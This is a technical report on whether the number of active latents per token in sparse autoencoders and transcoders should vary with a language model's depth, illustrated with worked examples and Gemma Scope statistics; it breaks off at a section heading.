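# Should the Number of Active Features per Token Vary with Network Depth?

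## What it means to count the active features at a layer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms a person can follow. One of its standard tools is the sparse dictionary, a much simpler network trained on a language model's internal activity. For each word or word fragment, the dictionary describes that activity as a short list of active units, many of which match recognisable concepts. Researchers have to decide how long the list may be. They also have to decide whether that length should vary from layer to layer, since language models have dozens of layers and the activity at the third is quite unlike the activity at the thirtieth.

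### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model can process a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through its layers. In the usual transformer design a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old content in place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps at layer $l$ and token $t$ roughly as

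$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. The running sum is the residual stream. Since every block only adds to it, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some later block cancels it. Most of the trouble with counting features by layer goes back to this fact.

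### Concepts as directions

Interpretability researchers usually assume that a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors. The concept "this text is French" would have its own direction, and the further a token's vector extends along it, the more strongly the concept would be present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had trouble defining a feature exactly and considered three working definitions. In this report, a feature is a concept that the model itself represents. The paper writes a vector that holds several features at once as a weighted sum, $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength.

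A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones by letting their directions overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it.

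The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition to the definition. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder of a stated type must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. In the survey's smallest case, two rare features share one dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) recovers nearly all of it as the features become rarer.

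Superposition works because few features are active at once. A layer may be able to represent an enormous number of features across all possible texts, but only a small number of them are active on any one token. This report is about that smaller number. Nobody knows it for a trained language model, but in synthetic data the experimenter does. For example, if there are 80 features and each is nonzero with probability 0.05, an average of four are active, so the true L0 is four.

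### The sparse autoencoder and its measurements

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It takes a vector $x$ from the model, expresses it through a few active units, and rebuilds it. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

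The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is one learned direction, and there are many more columns than the model has dimensions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 ,$$

the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a charge of $\lambda$ for every nonzero entry. Earlier SAEs charged for the sum of the activations, which is easier to optimise but, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also pushes every positive activation towards zero. Their own SAEs drop the charge and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.

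Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model is supposed to contain. The distinction matters for counting because a latent is a guess at a feature, and one feature may correspond to several latents or to none.

Researchers report three figures for almost every dictionary. L0, the active count, is the number of latents with a nonzero activation on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures what the reconstruction misses. If $y$ is the vector that the dictionary should produce and $\bar{y}$ its average over tokens, then

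$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert_2^2},$$

so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always answering with the average. For an SAE, $y$ is the input itself. The same FVU does not have the same consequences everywhere. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in a reconstruction of the residual stream hurts the model's predictions more than splicing in a reconstruction of one MLP's output, even though FVU is about equal at both sites. They suspect that this is because one block's output is normally a small part of the stream.

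The third figure is the share of dead latents. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died, but they reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a window of about 8.2 million tokens and reports that between 3% and 41% of latents were dead in dictionaries of equal size, depending on the training method. L0 does not measure this, since a dictionary can have the same L0 whether or not half its latents are dead.

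As an invented example, suppose the model has four dimensions, the SAE has five latents and no bias terms, and the encoder and decoder use the same direction for each latent. The token is *fromage*, in a French sentence about cheese, and its vector is $x = (3.0,\ 2.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.2)$. The function $\sigma$ sets every reading below 0.5 to zero.

| Latent | Direction | Reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
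| 1, French text | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2, noun | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3, food | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4, inside quotation marks | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5, legal contract | (0, 0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.38 | 0 |

Three latents are nonzero, so L0 on this token is 3, and the decoder returns $3.0\,d_1 + 2.1\,d_2 + 0.9\,d_3 = (3.0,\ 2.1,\ 0.9,\ 0)$. The squared error is 0.04, about 0.3% of the original vector's squared length of 14.26.

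Lowering the threshold to 0.3 turns on latent 5, although the sentence doesn't mention a contract. Most of the latent's value comes from "food", whose direction overlaps with its own. The count rises to four, and the squared error also rises, to 0.31.

The count also depends on $\lambda$, the penalty for each active latent. Dropping latent 3 raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.85, so keeping it lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ is below 0.81. With $\lambda = 1$, the best description of this vector has two latents. The model is the same in both cases.

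### Three dictionaries, three layer profiles

An SAE trained on the residual stream describes everything that the stream carries at that depth, however long ago some earlier layer wrote it. Often a researcher wants to know what a particular layer adds, and for this there is the transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues define it with almost the same formulas as an SAE, but its input is the vector that enters an MLP block and its target is what the block puts out:

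$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1 ,$$

with $z(x)$ the activations of the latents. A transcoder latent may well respond to a concept that has been in the stream for ten layers. It is useful to the dictionary only if the block does something when that concept is present.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes one step further. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each latent read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

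$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. If five successive blocks all strengthen the same concept, one latent at the first of them can account for all five, and the active count registers it once.

Take "this text is French" in an imaginary model of six layers. The MLP at layer 1 recognises the language from the words, the MLPs at layers 2 and 3 strengthen the signal, and the remaining layers leave it in the stream untouched. If every dictionary works perfectly, this one concept adds the following to the active count at each layer:

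| Dictionary | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAEs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| One transcoder per layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the same concept in the same model, the three kinds of dictionary give a flat layer profile, a profile that stops halfway, and a single spike at the start. Each profile is accurate for what its dictionary measures. Summed over thousands of such concepts, the three feature counts could easily peak in different parts of the model.

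Real dictionaries show this repetition. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced the computation with one transcoder per layer. They found a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents at layer 1. They also note that the CLT's version hides an interaction in which the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent and the two groups then reinforced each other. If this interaction really takes place in the model, the CLT's shorter account is wrong about the mechanism.

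In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third and all three persist. Separate residual-stream SAEs on the five layers involved would need 13 latents, ten for the two old features and three for the new one. An ideal dictionary spanning those layers would need only three. They then trained a crosscoder, a dictionary that reads from and writes to many layers at once, on all the layers of an 18-layer model. It described the whole model's activity with far fewer active latents than 18 separate SAEs did at comparable reconstruction error. Much of the total count from per-layer SAEs therefore comes from counting the same material again at different layers.

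Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before a single MLP block together with the block's output, and compared how strongly each latent wrote to the two places. The latents fell into three groups: those present only before the block, those present in both places, and those present only in the output, which they call "newly computed". One newly computed latent responded to words for uniqueness in general, and its strongest inputs were latents for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". The middle group suggests that MLP blocks pass on many features they did not create, often along a somewhat different direction, so a transcoder's count includes relayed features as well as new ones. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) treats the two sources separately, pairing a feature already in the stream with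 one from an MLP's update to find which later feature they jointly predict.

The French example is simpler than French in a real model. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) ranks the latents of residual-stream SAEs by how much more active they are on one language than on nine others. Some latent must rank first at every layer, so the ranking doesn't show by itself that the concept persists. The paper's ablations are better evidence. Removing the directions of a language's top two latents from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B damaged the model's predictions on text in that language much more than on other text, though the amount varied widely between layers. For French, removing both directions together did more harm at some layers than removing each separately would suggest. At six of the layers, the second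 French latent was also among the top two for Spanish. The SAE row of the table might therefore be 2 at some layers, or a little more than 1.

The features specific to French also change with depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports French-specific latents for word parts and verb endings at layers 5, 8 and 9, and for sentence structure and the flow of conversation at layers 11 to 14. More generally, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work as showing that most residual-stream features change little from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that feature directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially even where a feature remained strong.

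A CLT may also count French more than once. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages, then trained CLTs on those models. In the 12-layer models, language-specific latents were mostly in the early and late layers, with latents shared between languages in the middle. A small set of late latents read the language from the early ones and steered the output towards it. These late latents plausibly do a separate job, promoting French words in the output rather than detecting them in the input. If so, it is correct to count them again.

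Published counts also differ in whether they cover one layer or all layers. Ameisen and colleagues report a total L0 across all layers of 88 for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, and 235 for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The CLT for the smaller model has 17 layers, so 88 comes to about five latents per layer. Lieberum and colleagues report an L0 of about 50 for SAEs at a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, so their figure is not directly comparable with those totals.

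### Layer, token, latent

An average count hides variation of more than one kind. Write $f_i^{\ell}(t)$ for the activation of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ on token $t$, and $p_i^{\ell}$ for the share of tokens on which that latent is active. Then

$$N(\ell,t) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[f_i^{\ell}(t) > 0\big], \qquad L_0(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_t\, N(\ell,t) = \sum_i p_i^{\ell} .$$

The layer profile is how the average number of active features, or L0, varies from layer to layer. Within one layer, the count can also vary from token to token. An L0 of 50 may mean 50 active features on every token, or 10 on a comma and 120 on a surname. L0 is also the sum of the latents' firing rates, which can differ widely. Fifty latents that are always active give an L0 of 50, and so do 50,000 latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. Lieberum and colleagues observed that wider SAEs mostly have rarer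 latents, but that a cluster of extremely frequent ones remains. Two layers with the same L0 can therefore have very different dictionaries.

All of these counts weight every active latent equally. In the *fromage* example, "food" at 0.9 adds as much to L0 as "French text" at 3.0. Lieberum and colleagues weighted each active latent by its estimated effect on the model's prediction and compared the resulting effective number of active latents with the plain count.

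### Two questions about one number

Papers on sparse dictionaries report one number, L0, that seems to bear on two easily confused questions. The first is how many concepts the model holds at a given layer. The second is how many latents the dictionary should be allowed at that layer, which depends on what the dictionary is used for and how much an error matters.

The best allowance of active latents at a layer can be higher or lower than the number of concepts the layer holds. A layer might hold a few concepts that are hard to reconstruct, so that each takes several latents and a large allowance reduces error. Another might hold many faint concepts that a dictionary can leave out with little increase in error. In a CLT, the allowance at a late layer can be close to zero because latents from earlier layers already write most of that layer's output. Similarly, the French row of the table has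 a count of zero at five layers where the stream still carries the concept.

Reconstruction error does not settle the first question. Gao and colleagues found that error falls smoothly as a dictionary is allowed to use more latents, along a curve regular enough to fit with a formula. No point on such a curve marks where additional latents stop representing real concepts. They also describe an extreme case in which a dictionary of unlimited width could rebuild any vector perfectly with one active latent, because it would have a latent for every direction. Its L0 would be 1 at every layer of every model and would carry no information about concepts.

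Researchers have taken four positions on how many latents should be active at a layer. The simplest is to use one setting at every layer, which leaves a single number to choose and makes the layers easy to compare. The second is to fix only the average and let the count vary from token to token. The third is that each layer has a correct count, which the researcher should find because a dictionary with too few or too many active latents learns the wrong directions. The fourth, which Zhuo and colleagues implemented for CLTs, is to give each token one budget of active latents for the whole model and have the layers compete for it.

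## The case for one setting at every layer

Google's two large public suites of dictionaries, and several smaller ones, use the same settings at every layer of the model, partly for convenience. There is also a principled argument that L0, the number of active features per token, trades brevity against accuracy. Raising it makes the description of each token more accurate but longer, and nothing in the model determines which value is right.

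For a GPT-4 dictionary with 131,072 latents, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their error curves gives a normalised error of about 0.42 when 32 latents are active, 0.37 when 64 are and 0.34 when 128 are. Each doubling therefore removes roughly a tenth of the remaining error. If the choice of L0, the number of active latents, is only a trade-off between sparsity and error, there is little reason to set it differently at layer 3 and layer 30, though *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) rejects this view and argues that L0 has a correct value.

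A common setting also makes layers comparable. Suppose the SAE at layer 5 has 50 active latents and misses 20% of the variance, while the SAE at layer 20 has 200 and misses 15%. We can't tell from these figures which layer is easier to describe. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies what SAEs fail to reconstruct, deals with this problem by fixing a target L0 and using the SAE closest to it at each layer. It does this for both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, though Llama Scope, a suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has only one L0 per layer to choose from.

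Using one setting at every layer also saves compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of two models, 204 places in all, and released over 2,000 SAEs. The work took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes. Trying one more setting at each place would add another 204 training runs.

Tuning each layer separately would also require a measure of success, and the field has not agreed on one. Lieberum and colleagues noted this in 2024, as did McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor suite for Google's Gemma 3 models. Reconstruction error cannot serve as the measure because it nearly always falls as latents are added, and Gao and colleagues' quality measures give conflicting results on whether a higher L0 is better.

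### TopK

The most direct way to impose one setting is TopK, which Gao and colleagues took over in 2024 from older work on autoencoders. For each token, the encoder subtracts a learned bias from the model's vector and computes one reading per latent. The rule keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets all the others to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those that survive:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

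The loss needs no sparsity penalty because TopK already limits the number of active features, though Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary term to prevent dead latents. In the *fromage* example, $k = 3$ keeps "French text", "noun" and "food". With $k = 4$, TopK also keeps "legal contract", which has the next largest reading (0.38), because it always keeps exactly $k$ features.

TopK replaced the L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the activations and so pulls them all towards zero. For a single latent whose correct strength is 3.0, training with the L1 penalty minimises $(3.0 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at $f = 3.0 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, this latent settles at 2.8, and a faint latent with a correct strength of 0.15 goes to zero. TopK leaves the first latent at 3.0.

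TopK also gives exact control over L0, because L0 equals $k$. With an L1 penalty, a researcher picks $\lambda$ and learns the L0 only after training the SAE. To compare other activation functions with TopK at an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between SAEs they had trained at other L0 values. They found that TopK reconstructed better than the older ReLU design at the same L0, by a margin that grew with dictionary size. TopK also removed many of the weak activations that don't fit a latent's apparent meaning.

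With one setting, $k$ only has to be chosen once for the whole model. *MMDiff*, a set of dictionaries for comparing multimodal models, uses $k = 50$ at 32 layers of a model derived from Llama 3.1 8B. The original TopK work doesn't show that one $k$ suits every depth, though, because Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders at only one layer per model, layer 8 of GPT-2 small and a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They chose late layers that they expected to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token, so they were already assuming that layers differ.

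### Equal count and equal price

"The same setting at every layer" can mean either the same number of active latents, $k$, or the same penalty, $\lambda$, for each active latent. With the same penalty, activating a latent on a token is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than $\lambda$, so L0 can differ between layers without anyone setting it layer by layer.

Take two invented layers, each with a total squared error of 1 before any latent is active.

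| Layer | Error removed by each successive latent | Error with 3 latents | Error at a price of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.25 (2 latents) |
| B | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.28 (4 latents) |

Both schemes use six latents in total. Applying the same penalty per active latent at both layers moves one latent from layer A, where it reduced the error by 0.10, to layer B, where it reduces the error by 0.12. The total error falls from 0.55 to 0.53, and the two layers end up with similar quality.

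This holds more generally. Write $R_\ell(k)$ for the error at layer $\ell$ with $k$ active latents, and treat $k$ as continuous. A common price leads every layer to the point where

$$-\frac{dR_\ell}{dk}\bigg|_{k = k_\ell} = \lambda .$$

If each additional latent reduces error less than the one before, using the same penalty per active latent at every layer gives the smallest total error for a given total number of active latents. An equal penalty is therefore more efficient than an equal number of latents at every layer, provided that a unit of error matters equally at every layer, which is hard to check.

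### One price for layers of different scale

Using the same penalty at every layer also requires activations to be on the same scale. Lieberum and colleagues report that the raw length of activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If the vectors at one layer are ten times as long as at another, their squared errors are a hundred times as large, so a penalty that is strict at the layer with shorter vectors is almost negligible at the layer with longer ones.

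Gemma Scope's solution was to divide the activations at each place by a constant $C$ before training, choosing $C$ so that the mean squared length became 1:

$$x = \frac{x_{\text{raw}}}{C}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert_2^2 = 1 .$$

The same $\lambda$ then has roughly the same effect everywhere. After training, Lieberum and colleagues multiplied the biases and activation thresholds by $C$ so users can feed in raw activations. They also used one learning rate and one bandwidth throughout. The bandwidth controls how the thresholds learn, and they had checked their value for it at several layers and sites.

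The one difference the scaling leaves between layers is how much of the mean squared length comes from the average vector. Mean squared length is the squared length of the average vector plus the variance around it, and the decoder's bias can supply the average vector without any active latents. If the average accounts for half of the total at one layer and a tenth at another, the variance left for the latents is 0.5 at the first and 0.9 at the second. Relative to that variance, the penalty from the same $\lambda$ is 1.8 times as large at the first layer.

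Older dictionaries for GPT-2 small may show what happens without scaling. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, then drops to 59 at layer 11. The L1 loss per active latent is about twelve times as large at layer 11 as at layer 0, which suggests that the activations grew. Part of the rise in L0 may have occurred because the L1 penalty became relatively weaker as the activations grew. Yet the variance explained fell from 99% at layer 0 to 92% at layer 9, so the later layers were harder to reconstruct even with many more latents.

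### The counts that Gemma Scope reached

Google stores the Gemma Scope SAEs in folders named after their average L0. The table below gives residual-stream figures from *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* and *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*. The folder names don't give the penalty, so the columns match the SAEs by rank, assuming that each layer of a model had the same series of penalties. The row for layer 20 of the 9B base model leaves out two SAEs, with L0s of 53 and 276, that seem to belong to a separate study of dictionary width.

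| Model and number of latents | Layer | Highest price | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 65k | 5 | 17 | 29 | 53 | 105 | 211 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65k | 12 | 21 | 38 | 72 | 141 | 297 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65k | 16 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 128 | 244 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131k | 20 | 11 | 19 | 34 | 62 | 114 | 221 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131k | 36 | 10 | 17 | 30 | 51 | 93 | 180 |
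| Gemma 2 9B instruction-tuned, 131k | 20 | 13 | 24 | 43 | 81 | 153 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B instruction-tuned, 131k | 31 | 13 | 22 | 37 | 63 | 109 | – |

At an apparently equal sparsity penalty, the middle layers have the most active latents, but the differences are modest. They also depend on the penalty, even within one model and one training method. At the highest penalty, Google's SAEs for layers 12 and 16 of the 2B model have the same number of active latents. At the lowest, the layer 12 SAE has 297 and the layer 16 SAE has 244. Similarly, in the instruction-tuned model, the SAEs for layers 20 and 31 both have 13 active latents at the highest penalty, but at the lowest, layer 31 has about 30% fewer than layer 20.

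Published lists of L0 by layer often mix settings, which can produce a false profile. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the L0 of one SAE, with 16,384 latents, for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, starting with 105, 102, 141, 59, 124 and 68. This zigzag probably comes from which SAE was chosen at each layer. At layer 2, Google offers SAEs with L0s of 13, 24, 53, about 141 and 304, and the listed SAE is the fourth of these five. At layer 10, the listed SAE has an L0 of 77 and is the third of five. Both choices are consistent with picking the SAE whose L0 is closest to 100.

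The same thing happens in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), whose list for the wide SAEs of Gemma 2 9B has an L0 of 34 at layer 20 and 51 at layer 36. The later layer appears to have more active latents because 34 is the third value in Google's series for layer 20, while 51 is the fourth in its series for layer 36. Layer 36 has fewer active latents than layer 20 at every matched rank.

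### Gemma Scope 2 and the return to a target count

Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It moved from an equal price towards an equal count. McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold, but replaced the fixed charge per latent with a quadratic penalty around a target $L_0^\star$:

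$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2 .$$

The loss rises when the number of active latents is above or below the target, so the penalty for activating one more latent is no longer the same at every layer. It increases at layers that would otherwise use too many latents and becomes negative, encouraging more activation, at layers that would use too few.

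The technical paper lists targets of 10 and 100 for the SAEs at every layer. At four layers, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, it lists targets of 10, 50 and 150. It mentions no change of target with depth. The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* labels targets of 10–20 "small", 30–60 "medium" and 60–150 "large", although Google gave the top range as 90–150 when it announced the release. These ranges are wide enough that a target could rise from 10 at an early layer to 20 at a late one and still be labelled "small". Each SAE's configuration file records its exact L0, so comparisons between layers should use that figure instead of the label.

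### Equal counts, unequal quality

When the count is fixed at every layer, the error varies a good deal between layers. In *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, researchers in the MATS programme released SAEs trained on the residual stream of several Gemma models. These SAEs use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token (L0), and a nested "Matryoshka" design, in which the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on must each reconstruct the input without the rest. At every listed layer, L0 is 40 for Gemma 2 2B and 60 for Gemma 2 9B.

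In the 9B model, FVU rises from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.32 at layer 20, then falls to 0.23 at layer 31 before rising again. The latents at layer 20 therefore miss about five times as much of the variance as those at layer 0, which a user could not tell from the matching L0s. The 2B model's errors can be compared with the Gemma Scope counts from layers where the sparsity penalty was probably constant.

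| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | L0 in Gemma Scope, 16k latents | FVU in the standard Matryoshka SAEs, L0 = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 77 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 84 | 0.28 |
| 18 | 74 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 70 | 0.24 |
| 23 | 75 | 0.27 |

Layer 14 has the highest count of active features in one suite and the highest error in the other, and both values rise again at layer 23. The suites differ in width, training data and method, so they probably agree because some of the model's layers are harder to describe with a short list of features. This doesn't necessarily mean that those layers hold more concepts.

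Lieberum and colleagues plotted fidelity against L0 at roughly evenly spaced layers of both Gemma 2 models and described performance as consistent and smoothly varying. Gradual changes from layer to layer can still add up to a large gap between distant layers, as they do in the Matryoshka SAEs.

Applying the same trade-off between sparsity and error at every layer would narrow this gap only a little. It raises L0 by about a quarter from layer 5 to layer 14. If Gemma's errors fell by about a tenth with each doubling of L0, as Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, layer 14 would need around seven times as many active latents as layer 5 to match its FVU. That rate may not carry over to Gemma, but equalizing FVU would clearly require a much larger change in L0 than equalizing the trade-off. It isn't obviously better, because the same FVU can do much more damage at some places in a model than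 at others.

Defenders of a common setting can also reply that users don't have to follow it. Gemma Scope offers five or six L0s at many layers, so a user who thinks layer 12 needs more latents than layer 5 can use the SAE with an L0 of 141 at layer 12 and the one with 53 at layer 5. This reply is weaker for Gemma Scope 2, where most layers have only two target L0s, 10 and 100, and the "medium" band that Google recommends for most tasks is available at only four depths. A user who chooses layer by layer also needs a way to tell which SAE is better, and defenders of a common setting assume that nobody has such a measure.

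## The case for letting each token decide

TopK with *k* = 50 gives 50 active latents to a comma and 50 to a rare surname. Supporters of a variable count think this is wrong at any depth, because tokens at the same layer differ in how much there is to describe. A fixed count gives easy tokens more latents than they need and hard tokens too few, and no choice of *k* avoids both mistakes.

The clearest case is the start token, a special marker that many language models put at the beginning of every text. No earlier token can influence it, so its vector at a given layer is always the same. A single latent with the right direction could reconstruct that vector, yet TopK still uses all *k*. The next few tokens also seem easier to reconstruct than later ones. Lieberum and colleagues measured the error of their SAEs by position in the text at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the start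 token. In the residual stream, the error rose quickly from close to zero over the first few tokens, then more slowly before levelling off. A token further into a text has more context to draw on, so its vector can carry more information.

### One budget for a whole batch

The smallest change to TopK is to apply the limit to many tokens at once. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies it to a batch, the group of tokens that a dictionary processes in one training step (4,096 in the paper's experiments). BatchTopK pools the encoder's readings for all *n* tokens in the batch, keeps the *n* × *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds each token from its remaining latents. Training minimises the squared error plus the same auxiliary term that TopK uses against dead latents.

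Suppose a batch has two tokens and the average budget is 2. On token A, four latents have strengths of 9, 8, 7 and 1. On token B, the strengths are 5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. TopK keeps two on each token: 9 and 8 on A, 5 and 0.5 on B. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight, which are 9, 8, 7 and 5, so A has three active latents and B has one. If the decoder directions are orthonormal (at right angles to one another and of length 1), the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded strengths:

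$$\text{TopK: } 7^2 + 1^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 50.2, \qquad \text{BatchTopK: } 1^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 1.45 .$$

Both rules use four latents in total. With orthonormal directions, no other choice of four gives a smaller error.

Real decoder directions overlap, so the strongest latent isn't always the most useful. In the *fromage* example, "legal contract" was stronger than "inside quotation marks", but activating it made the reconstruction worse. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, calls the assumption that strength tracks usefulness the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. TopK relies on this assumption only to compare latents on the same token. BatchTopK also compares strengths between tokens, so the length of each token's vector matters. If token B's vector were 30 times as long, its strengths would be 150, 15, 12 and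 6, and BatchTopK would give three latents to B and one to A, even though the mix of latents on B would be the same as before. Ayonrinde avoids this by scaling every token's vector to length 1. Gemma Scope uses one scaling constant per layer, which leaves the differences in length between tokens in place.

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8 and Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, with averages of 16, 32 and 64 active latents per token. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better at the same average. This is fairly direct evidence against a fixed count, because the two methods differ only in whether they select latents per token or per batch. BatchTopK's counts ranged from one latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

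### From batch to threshold

Under BatchTopK, a token's count depends on which other tokens are in the batch. If the batch held two copies of token A, the four largest readings would be 9, 9, 8 and 8, and each copy would get two latents. Token A gets three when it is batched with token B. This dependence is tolerable in training, where batches are large and mixed, but a researcher analysing one sentence wants a description that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

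Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch with a threshold once training is over. They record the smallest reading that survives in each of a number of batches and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{\, z_{i,j}(X) \;:\; z_{i,j}(X) > 0 \,\}\big],$$

where $z_{i,j}(X)$ is the activation of latent *j* on token *i* of batch *X*. From then on, the dictionary sets every reading below θ to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the batch with tokens A and B, the smallest survivor is 5. If the smallest survivor in a second batch were 3, the threshold would be 4, and A would still have three active latents and B one, whatever else the text contained. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which adds latents that stay active over longer stretches of text, uses the same arrangement.

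With a threshold, the average count is no longer exactly *k*. A text containing only tokens like A would average three active latents, and a text containing only tokens like B would average one. The average stays close to the researcher's chosen *k* only for text that resembles the training data.

### A learned threshold for each latent

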